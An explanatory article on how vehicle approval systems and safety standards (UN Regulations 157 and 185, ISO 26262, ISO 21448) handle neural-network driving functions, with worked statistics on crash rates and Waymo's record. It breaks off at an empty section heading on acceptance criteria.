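# How vehicle approval and safety standards treat machine-learned driving functions

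## How vehicles are approved, and what changes when driving is learned

Vehicle safety regulation determines which cars, vans, buses and lorries may be sold and what their makers must show beforehand. It developed around parts such as brakes, tyres and headlamps, for which an authority can specify what the part must do, test a sample and compare the result with a required value. Over the past decade, makers have moved more and more of the driving into software, and the software that interprets camera images and predicts what other road users will do now consists largely of neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using huge numbers of examples until the outputs are right often enough. Engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but they do not write the resulting rules and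 usually cannot read them from the trained network.

Learned components of this kind already drive private cars under a person's supervision and robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count that CTV News reported in June 2026. Regulators have had to decide what to do about these vehicles without the complete specification their methods used to rely on.

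### Two ways onto the market

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan use type-approval. A maker submits a vehicle design, or type, to a public approval authority. The authority checks the design against the rules, often through a test organisation it has designated (a technical service), and the maker may sell the vehicle only after approval. Under the revised 1958 UN agreement on vehicle rules (United Nations, 2016), the maker must then certify that every vehicle it produces is identical to the approved type. The authority examines the maker's quality system before granting approval, and the two agree a plan of repeat checks on production.

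The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that each vehicle meets the federal standards and no official checks it before sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can buy cars on the open market, test them and order a recall.

The European and US systems differ in who checks a car and when, but their requirements can be nearly identical. UN Regulation 13-H, on car brakes, and the US standard FMVSS 135 both require a car with cold brakes, travelling at V kilometres per hour, to stop within 0.1V + 0.006V² metres, which is 70 metres from 100 km/h. Both also limit the force the test driver may put on the pedal to 500 newtons. In Europe a technical service tests the brakes before the car goes on sale. In the US the manufacturer certifies that the car complies, and is responsible if NHTSA's own test measures a longer stopping distance.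 Learned driving functions are a problem for both systems because nobody has a comparable formula for what counts as passing.

### From Geneva to national law

Most of the rules that type-approval authorities apply come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Governments vote there, and industry helps draft the rules. Six working parties prepare the texts, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). One of them, GRVA, dates from June 2018 and handles automated and connected vehicles.

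Under the 1958 Agreement, a new regulation first needs four-fifths of the votes at the World Forum, with at least half of the parties taking part. The UN Secretary-General then notifies all parties, and the regulation stands unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A government that dislikes the regulation can decline to apply it, or stop applying it later with a year's notice. A government that applies it may keep its own national rules alongside, but has to accept UN approvals from other countries "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". The main purpose of the agreement is this mutual recognition, which lets a car approved by the Dutch authority go on sale in Japan. The European Union also makes many UN regulations compulsory by writing them into its own type-approval law.

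The United States, Canada and China never joined. They are instead parties to the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), which works with both type-approval and self-certification and does not provide for mutual recognition. Adopting a text requires consensus, so a single government can block it by objecting, provided it explains its objection in writing within 60 days. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, calls the resulting global technical regulations non-binding templates. Governments need not adopt them, but one that votes in favour must put the text through its own rulemaking process, give reasons if it declines to adopt it, and report every year until it has either adopted or declined it.

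On 24 June 2026 the World Forum used both routes to adopt the first worldwide rules on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. According to CTV News, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour, and 13 countries voted for the global regulation. The global regulation was established that day, but no manufacturer has to comply until a government adopts it. Regulation 185 is still in its six-month objection period, and GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, expects it to take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month" instead, which does not fit the treaty's timetable.

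The next steps vary by country. NHTSA put the draft out for comment in January 2026 and asked, among other things, where it would conflict with existing federal standards. As of May, there was no federal safety rule for automated driving. China's delegate told GRVA in January that her country was preparing a regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Six weeks after the Geneva vote, China's industry ministry released a mandatory national standard, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported.

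At that January session, the Swiss delegate asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities would also cover authorities that merely receive another country's approval. The British delegate replied that they would apply only to the authority granting it. This hardly matters for a brake, because a stopping distance of 70 metres means the same thing in every country. But approving a driving system involves judging a large body of evidence, and under mutual recognition the other countries accept that judgement when they accept the car.

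### The driving task and who performs it

Traditional law splits road safety between the vehicle, which has to meet technical standards, and the driver, who has to hold a licence. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body of 69 countries, describes licensing in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) as a check of fitness, knowledge and practical skill. A licence doesn't guarantee safe driving, but it gives grounds for trust, backed up by the driver's own liability. Once software drives, the vehicle authority, rather than the licence examiner, has to judge whether the driver can be trusted, and the person in the seat is no longer liable for the driving.

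Engineers divide driving into strategic, tactical and operational layers. The strategic layer, choosing a destination and a route, stays with the user or the fleet operator. The other two make up the dynamic driving task, which is everything that has to happen in real time. Noticing that the lorry ahead is slowing and planning to overtake it is tactical, while steering and accelerating to carry out the plan is operational. A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to perform the dynamic driving task. One system's ODD might be limited to divided motorways in dry weather at up to 95 km/h.

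SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), known as J3016, provides the usual scale for dividing driving between person and machine. Level 0 means no automation. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but at either level a driver has to supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 nobody has to take over within the defined conditions. Level 5 would cover every condition in which a human can drive.

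The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Systems below it are called driver control assistance systems (DCAS) and leave the driver responsible, while those above it are called automated driving systems (ADS). Highways News reported in summer 2024 that UN rules for DCAS were due to take effect that September (*Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*).

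An SAE level describes the role of the driver or system, not how well either performs it. Someone who ignores the road while using a Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and a Level 4 system can drive badly. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment and the driver keeps driving. SAE states that J3016 is not a safety standard, which advertising tends to leave out.

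Older regulations assume a human driver, even in details such as the brake test's pedal-force limit, which means little in a car without a pedal. The World Forum therefore amended roughly 90 existing regulations at its June 2026 session so that they would still work for vehicles with an ADS, including those without driver controls. A Council of the EU document about the session listed Regulation 13-H as a candidate for amendment.

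### Requirement, test and trace

Mechanical parts are approved as in the brake example, with a written requirement, a physical test on a bench or a track, and a pass mark. This method first fell short with electronics, because a system such as an electronic stability program, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, can fail in more ways than a track test can reveal. Authorities added simulation, according to the International Transport Forum. UN regulations on braking and steering also began to require a documented safety concept for the electronics, and the authority checks how the system behaves when something in it fails.

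The industry turned to ISO 26262 to produce that kind of evidence. This international standard, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers only hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Compliance is voluntary in most places, but a maker that did not comply would struggle to justify that to an authority or a court.

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a function could misbehave and rate each one in each driving situation on three scales: severity of the harm (S0 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation occurs (E0 to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it would be for an ordinary driver to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. For ratings above zero, ISO's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7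 gives A, and anything lower requires only normal quality management. A power-steering motor that turns the wheel by itself at motorway speed scores S3, E4 and C3, so it is rated D.

The engineers derive a safety goal from the hazard, in this case that the motor must never apply torque without a request. They break the goal down into technical requirements, such as comparing two torque sensors every few milliseconds and cutting the power if their readings differ, then into software requirements, and finally into individual functions in the code. They must be able to trace every function to a requirement and every requirement to a test. Electronic hardware at level D also has a target of fewer than one random failure per hundred million hours of operation.

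Testers then measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, which reveals any branches that never ran. For level D the standard highly recommends a demanding measure called modified condition/decision coverage. If the program contains the line "if speed exceeds 10 and the sensors disagree, cut the motor", the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

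All of this hangs on the sentence at the top of the chain, the one that states what the system is supposed to do.

### A network that detects pedestrians

A network that finds pedestrians in images from a forward camera, for example, receives a few million numbers, the colour values of the pixels, and passes them through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a score between 0 and 1. The next piece of software treats any rectangle scoring above a threshold, say 0.5, as a person. The network is trained on a large collection of images on which people have drawn the correct rectangles by hand.

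An engineer following ISO 26262 would begin by writing the requirement. "Detect every pedestrian within 80 metres" is hard to use as one because there is no definition of a pedestrian that a tester could apply to pixels. People push bicycles, carry mattresses, sit in wheelchairs, stand half hidden behind vans and appear life-size on posters. Labelled images are used in place of a definition, but they are only a sample. If anyone could write a full definition, there would be little reason to train a network. Detecting every pedestrian is also unachievable. Lowering the detection threshold finds more pedestrians but also produces more false detections, and a car that brakes hard for those can be hit from behind. The requirement therefore becomes a detection rate, and people then have to agree on which pedestrians, and in what light, the rate should cover.

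The International Transport Forum cites a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found the following year that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors and computer had not broken, so an analysis of malfunctions would have found little.

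Code coverage is even less informative. The program that runs the network is short and repeats the same steps for each layer, multiplying by the weights, adding, and setting negative results to zero. A single photograph of an empty car park will execute practically every line of it. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the detector useless but leave the coverage figure unchanged. Coverage works for ordinary software because programmers express their decisions as branches in the code, whereas a network's decisions are in its weights, which coverage does not measure.

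A high overall detection rate can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose that a test set contains 100,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in wheelchairs, and that the network finds 99.9 per cent of everyone else but misses 40 of those 100. The overall rate is still 99.86 per cent. The calculation that makes rare hardware faults tolerable doesn't help here either, because it assumes that failures are independent. If a detector missed each pedestrian at random in one frame out of a hundred, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames would be 10⁻²⁰. But a network that misses a person in a wheelchair in one frame will probably miss them in the next, since almost nothing in the picture has changed, and a backup copy of the same network will fail with it.

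The International Transport Forum notes that even billions of kilometres of testing would not guarantee that nearly all safety-relevant events had occurred. The Forum recommends randomising test scenarios because makers can tune a system to any fixed list. It also warns about developers who collect data in neighbourhoods where testing is cheap and then deploy elsewhere.

Suppose the maker finds the wheelchair problem, adds 5,000 suitable images and retrains the network. With conventional code, an engineer would change one function, trace which others depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change all the weights at once. The new network may well be better with wheelchairs but slightly worse with children at dusk, and there is no list of changes from which an engineer could tell. Strictly speaking, the earlier test results apply to a network that is no longer in the car. Type-approval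 authorities used to worry about whether each manufactured part matched the approved one. Copies of software are identical, but retraining changes the approved type itself.

Two of the Forum's explanations need some qualification. Production systems generally run with fixed weights and change when the maker sends out an update, which is more manageable than the software its report describes, which may substantially rewrite itself in use. A network with fixed weights also produces the same output from the same input, apart from small rounding effects on parallel processors, although the report stresses that machine-learned systems are non-deterministic and can respond differently to the same sensor inputs. Such a network is hard to certify because a very slightly different image can produce a very different output, and a car on the road never receives exactly the same image twice.

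### Separate modules or a single model

How serious these difficulties are depends on how the maker has arranged the software. In the older arrangement, a perception module turns sensor data into a list of objects, a prediction module estimates where each will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module steers and brakes. Some of these modules may use neural networks, but the data passed between them is readable, for example "pedestrian, 23 metres ahead, moving left at 1.4 metres per second". Testers can compare that description with what was actually there, and an independent check can reject a path that runs through the pedestrian. The Tempe investigators could reconstruct from the records how the system's classification of the woman had kept changing, because the system produced intermediate results of this kind.

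In this chain, an error in an early stage carries through to the later ones. An object list also omits whatever its designers did not include, such as a glance over the shoulder from which a human driver can tell that someone is about to step off the kerb. An end-to-end model avoids this by going from sensor data to a driving path, or directly to steering and braking, in one trained network or a jointly trained chain. Developers usually train it to imitate recorded human driving, often with further training in simulation. It can learn to use the glance if the glance helped to predict what the human drivers did.

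A tester may have no list of detected pedestrians to compare with those actually present, and can then judge only the driving as a whole, in the situations someone has thought to try. Some developers add side outputs, including object lists, to make the model easier to inspect. These show that the network contains the information but do not prove that the planned path depends on it, and a model might correctly mark a pedestrian and still plan a path through them. European authorities faced this problem in practice with Tesla's approval.

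Dividing the system into modules doesn't make the old method work, though. The Tempe car was modular, and its perception stage was still a learned component without a full specification. Modules do make a failure easier to find, but this helps investigators more than it protects road users.

Lawmakers and standards bodies have produced a series of texts on vehicle approval and learned driving functions since 2018. Dates refer to publication or adoption unless a line gives entry into force.

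| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | ISO 26262, second edition | Faults in vehicle electronics |
| April 2020 | UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without a person |
| June 2020 | UN Regulation 156 | Software updates |
| June 2020 | UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping, the first UN rules for a Level 3 system |
| April 2021 | SAE J3016, revised | Levels of driving automation |
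| July 2021 | German act on autonomous driving | Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas |
| June 2022 | ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise with nothing broken |
| August 2022 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Type-approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles |
| May 2024 | UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorisation of self-driving vehicles and liability for them |
| September 2024 | UN Regulation 171 (entry into force) | DCAS |
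| December 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles |
| June 2026 | UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | ADS, worldwide |
| August 2026 | Chinese mandatory national standard | Safety requirements for ADS |
| September 2026 | SAE J3016, revised | New short descriptions of the levels |

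## How safe an automated vehicle must be

A brake passes or fails on its stopping distance in metres. For driving as a whole, lawmakers have tried several pass marks: a judgement about what society will tolerate, a comparison with a good human driver, a comparison with human driving in general, and a plain accident rate. Most legal texts mix these criteria, and a vehicle can easily meet one and fail another.

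### What the legal texts require

Car engineers took the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" from ISO 26262, which defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition works tolerably well for a steering motor, because the standard's integrity levels, from A to D, turn the judgement into a procedure. No similar procedure exists for a system that does all the driving, so an authority that has only this definition must decide for itself how many collisions society accepts.

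The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. A system exactly as dangerous as manual driving would therefore meet this standard. The definition does not specify which drivers to compare against, although the reference to comparable services suggests comparing a driverless shuttle with the bus it replaces.

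A closely related standard is positive risk balance, which the International Transport Forum defines as a computer driver being no less safe than a human one, and ideally safer. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made the idea prominent in 2017, when it said automated vehicles should be licensed only if they reduce harm compared with human driving. The comparison is usually with people as they actually drive, including drunk and tired drivers, so this standard is the easier one to meet.

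UN Regulation 185 and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 both use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. The UN text requires safety "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", in the wording of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). It also keeps the older requirement of freedom from unreasonable risk, which was in the draft that went to the vote, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The British Act sets its standard indirectly, by requiring the transport secretary to publish safety principles against which officials will judge each vehicle. The principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without automated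 vehicles, which applies positive risk balance to a whole country.

Neither text describes the competent and careful driver. On 31 May 2026, less than four weeks before the vote, Britain proposed explanatory wording for the UN regulation. Manufacturers would explain how they had determined what such a driver is and how they had applied the concept, taking national differences into account. They could build a reference driver, for instance from data on real drivers, and compare the system's results with it, or they could list how a competent and careful driver behaves and check that the system does the same. A related proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, adds that no single approach is presumed better and that a manufacturer may combine several. In practice, the manufacturer defines the driver its system has to match, and the approval authority has to decide whether the definition is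 fair.

The global regulation's driving requirements are also qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the text has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. US law requires federal standards to be specific and objective. The firm thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

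### The model driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the 2020 rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, defines a competent driver in numbers. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation uses a model of a skilled human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. It covers situations such as the cut-in, in which a slower car moves over from the next lane.

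Let v be the difference in speed between the two cars. Time to collision is the gap between them divided by v, or how long they would take to touch if neither changed speed. The system has to avoid a crash whenever the time to collision, at the moment the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, satisfies

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term accounts for braking. A car that slows at 6 m/s², which is hard braking but less than good tyres can manage on a dry road, closes v²/(2 × 6) metres of the gap before the speeds match. Dividing by v gives v/12 seconds. The second term allows 0.35 seconds in which the car is still closing at the full speed difference. With a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the two terms are 0.83 and 0.35 seconds, so the limit is about 1.18 seconds and the gap is 11.8 metres. At 20 m/s, the limit is 2.02 seconds and the gap is 40 metres.

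The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the system has about 1.07 seconds in total to respond. For comparison, an annex describes a human driver who needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. Closing at 10 m/s, this driver needs about 21 metres to avoid contact, while the formula gives the system 19 metres, counting the 0.72 seconds of warning. The comparison is rough because the two timings start at slightly different points, but the system has to do about as well as an alert and practised driver, and perhaps a little better.

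This standard is demanding for a human driver but lenient for a machine. A computer that reacted in a tenth of a second and braked at 8 m/s² could avoid the same crash with a gap of just over 7 metres. A general clause in the regulation requires the system to avoid any collision that it safely can, but the formula is the part a test engineer can measure.

The model also depends on motorway conditions, where a cut-in involves two cars, one gap and one speed difference. On a street with parked vans, a careful driver prevents collisions mainly by slowing down before anyone appears, and a reaction time does not capture that. Regulation 185 covers such streets as well as motorways, which partly explains why it leaves the numbers out.

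### How many miles a proof would take

In a note to the technical annex of the EU regulation, as published in 2022, the Commission suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The Commission drew the figure from accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and the note allows manufacturers to use other metrics. An applicant today would have to work from the current consolidated version of the regulation, dated 24 March 2026.

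Suppose a maker wants to prove such a rate by driving. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is very nearly e^(−Fn). A fleet that has driven n miles without a death has shown, with confidence C, that its true rate is below F if that chance is no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than a given level, a fleet has to drive, without a death, about three times the distance in which one death would be expected at that level. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this distance for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it is 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the EU's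 figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same calculation gives 30 million hours.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies, which is the most favourable case. One death, whoever caused it, raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Either distance would show only that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark. It would take about 11 billion miles to show that the fleet is 20 per cent better, with 95 per cent confidence and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size.

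Converting an hourly rate to a mileage rate also depends on speed. At 60 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.17 deaths per 100 million miles, far stricter than the American average, whereas at 15 miles per hour it is 0.67. At those speeds, the same hourly limit is four times as strict per mile for a motorway lorry as for a city robotaxi.

Makers can assess safety sooner by counting injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. If people have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the human benchmark Waymo uses, fewer than 800,000 miles without one would be enough. But the ratio of injuries to deaths in human driving reflects the mistakes people make. A system that rarely hits anything but occasionally fails to see a stationary lorry while travelling at speed could have an excellent injury record and a poor fatality record.

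*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to present practice. It notes that a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests roughly as much real-world test driving for Level 3 systems as for the latest Level 2 ones. If engineers derived the requirement for higher levels as they do for Level 2, the target would be infeasible. Road testing before approval therefore cannot prove safety by itself, so regulators also rely on simulation, track tests and an audit of the manufacturer's reasoning.

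### The Waymo record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has now driven enough miles for some of these comparisons. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars spend most time. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

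The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* in July 2026. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68% figure. An earlier study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025.

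| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |
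| Journal study, 56.7 million miles | Injury crash at an intersection | – | – | 96% | 87–99% |

The interval in the last row is the published one. The others are calculated from the crash counts, assuming that crashes occur independently and the human rate is known exactly, so they don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

The IIHS result is particularly persuasive because it comes from outside the company. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of every reported crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. They could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, Zoox or any other operator because only Waymo publishes its mileage. They warn that reading reports by hand cannot continue as fleets grow.

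How safe an automated vehicle appears depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 per cent fewer in Phoenix, but its own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rates are 6.71 and 1.95, so most of the difference comes from the human drivers. IIHS, using a different measure and an earlier period, found a 35 per cent reduction in San Francisco. In Austin it found Waymo 4 per cent worse than human drivers, though the sample was small.

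Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. The correction is reasonable, but without it the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's adjustment for location does not account for the miles its cars drive without passengers, which make up nearly half of its California total according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven one always has at least a driver, so this probably makes Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better. However, the empty miles are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is about the same size.

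More basically, the comparison is with average drivers, while the UN and British texts set the standard at competent and careful ones. IIHS's president, David Harkey, pointed out that the drivers in the comparison can be impaired or drowsy. There is no agreed crash rate for competent and careful drivers. If they had half as many injury crashes as average drivers, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would shrink to 64 per cent, and if they had a quarter as many, to 28 per cent.

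The record provides very little evidence about deaths. The large reduction in serious crashes is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles at the average American rate, too few for a useful comparison even if Waymo's count were zero. At an average of 15 miles per hour, those miles take about 18 million hours, short of the 30 million that the EU's figure would require. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of published data, concludes that it is too early to call automated vehicles safer in fatal crashes.

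The statistics also assume one system with a constant crash rate. Waymo has changed its software and vehicles repeatedly since it opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020, so its totals average over many versions, most of which are no longer in use. That should not reverse a reduction of this size, but it limits what the past miles can prove about a new version. How much of the evidence a maker must renew after an update is a separate question. The record also covers only Waymo. A European authority assessing another company's end-to-end model can learn from the Waymo figures that the thresholds are reachable, but not whether the applicant has reached them.

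### Safer on average, worse for some

An average injury rate doesn't show who gets hurt. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* separates macroscopic risk, the average danger a technology poses to society, from microscopic risk, the danger in particular situations, and argues that a safe system has to deal with both. For example, an otherwise excellent car might have a pedestrian detector that misses many people in wheelchairs. The figures below are invented and count serious injuries per 100 million miles.

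| People injured | Human drivers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 60 | 8 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 38 | 8 |
| Wheelchair users | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

An automated driving system that prevented four in five injuries overall but doubled the risk for wheelchair users could still meet a numerical limit on total injuries and have a positive risk balance. Its risk would also not be unreasonable under the EU definition, which refers to the overall level of risk for occupants and other road users together.

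Under UN Regulation 185, whether the system passes depends on which method the maker chooses, and the proposed guidance accepts both. The system probably passes if the maker compares total injuries with those of a reference population of careful drivers. It fails if the maker compares behaviour in each situation, because a competent and careful driver does not hit a wheelchair user crossing in plain view. The system would probably also pose an "unreasonable risk" in the ISO sense, since few people would call a doubled risk for disabled pedestrians morally acceptable, but this is a prediction about an authority's judgement, and two authorities might differ.

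The case for approving the car is serious. Delaying approval leads to 80 more serious injuries for every 100 million miles, and wheelchair users also benefit when they travel in vehicles. But the people who bear the extra risk did not choose it and may never ride in the car. The maker can also repair the fault, or keep the car off certain streets in the meantime, so the choice is seldom between this car now and no car at all. Philip Koopman and William Widen, in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), propose judging each crash separately. The maker would be liable if an attentive, unimpaired human would have avoided the crash, however good the fleet's average. Their proposal covers liability after a crash and leaves open what an authority should require beforehand. The International Transport Forum wants regulators to supplement simple comparisons with like-for-like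 ones and to examine how risk shifts between groups.

Crash statistics would be slow to reveal the shift. In this example, the improvement in the total is clear after 10 million miles, but detecting the doubling for wheelchair users with the same confidence and power takes about 400 million, more than Waymo has ever driven. Waymo's published figures show large reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians (93 per cent), cyclists (86 per cent) and motorcyclists (82 per cent), so the overall improvement does not hide an increase for any of these groups as a whole. But the figures count all pedestrians together, including children, wheelchair users and adults in bright coats.

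A direct test takes far less driving. If the detector misses 40 per cent of wheelchair users, ten runs past a wheelchair dummy on a track would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing the fault, but only if the test's designers had thought to include a wheelchair.

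## Failures without a fault: ISO 21448 and the standards for learned components

A car that fails to detect wheelchair users because nobody trained its network on them has no broken part and could still comply with ISO 26262. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in the engineers' specification or in the technology's capabilities.

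An adaptive cruise control has an insufficient specification if its rules on following distance are incomplete and let the car drive too close. A sensor whose range is too short has a performance insufficiency. The two are hard to separate in a learned component, because the training images are part of the specification. If a network misses wheelchairs, the maker may have left them out of the data, or the network may have learned poorly despite having plenty of examples. Adding images of wheelchairs would solve the first problem but perhaps not the second.

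ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. ISO 21448 covers the function itself, and ISO's overview of the two standards assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 alone. Some years earlier, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had pointed out this gap, noting that the older standard presupposes a full specification of each component. It also argued that more training data alone was unlikely to reduce the error rate enough for functions with a high integrity level.

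ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse. A driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers is a SOTIF problem, but the draft that ISO (2021) circulated a year before publication excludes a driver who attaches a fake hand to the wheel to fool the sensor.

### Triggering conditions and the four areas

An insufficiency can stay hidden for years until some circumstance on the road, which ISO 21448 calls a triggering condition, exposes it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. The system's poor classification is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a car is the triggering condition.

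In the standard's account, a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, such as the camera software, and that element produces a wrong output. If nothing later in the system corrects the output, the vehicle behaves dangerously. This causes harm only if someone is in the way and no one can regain control in time.

Sometimes several insufficiencies must coincide to cause a crash. ISO describes a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that watches the driver. A crash requires a condition that makes the car steer wrongly, an inattentive driver, and a condition that stops the cabin camera from noticing the inattention. Suppose that the first arises once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5% of the time, and the camera misses one lapse in 50. If the three are independent, they coincide once in a million hours. But a low sun can dazzle the forward camera, make the driver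 look away and wash out the cabin camera's picture all at once, so the true figure could be far closer to once in 1,000 hours.

Engineers can work out many triggering conditions for a conventional sensor from its physics. For example, metal bridges reflect radar and fog scatters light. They can't do the same from a neural network's weights, so they have to look for its triggering conditions mainly by testing and by consulting people who know traffic well.

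ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous. For the pedestrian detector, they might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: tests show that the car misses wheelchair users |
| Unknown | Area 4: a person crosses on stilts, which nobody has tested, and the car would stop | Area 3: a person crosses carrying a mattress, which nobody has tested, and the car would not stop |

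The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), drawing on the 2019 edition of the standard, explains that finding a hazard moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and reducing its risk moves it from Area 2 to Area 1. If the car responds unacceptably to a triggering condition, the maker changes the function, updates the requirements and repeats the analysis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes this loop in a safety case for a learned pedestrian-braking system. The maker can improve the system, restrict where it works, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. The 2022 edition added a clause on what the maker must do once customers are using the function, so the search for hazards continues after the sale.

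### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

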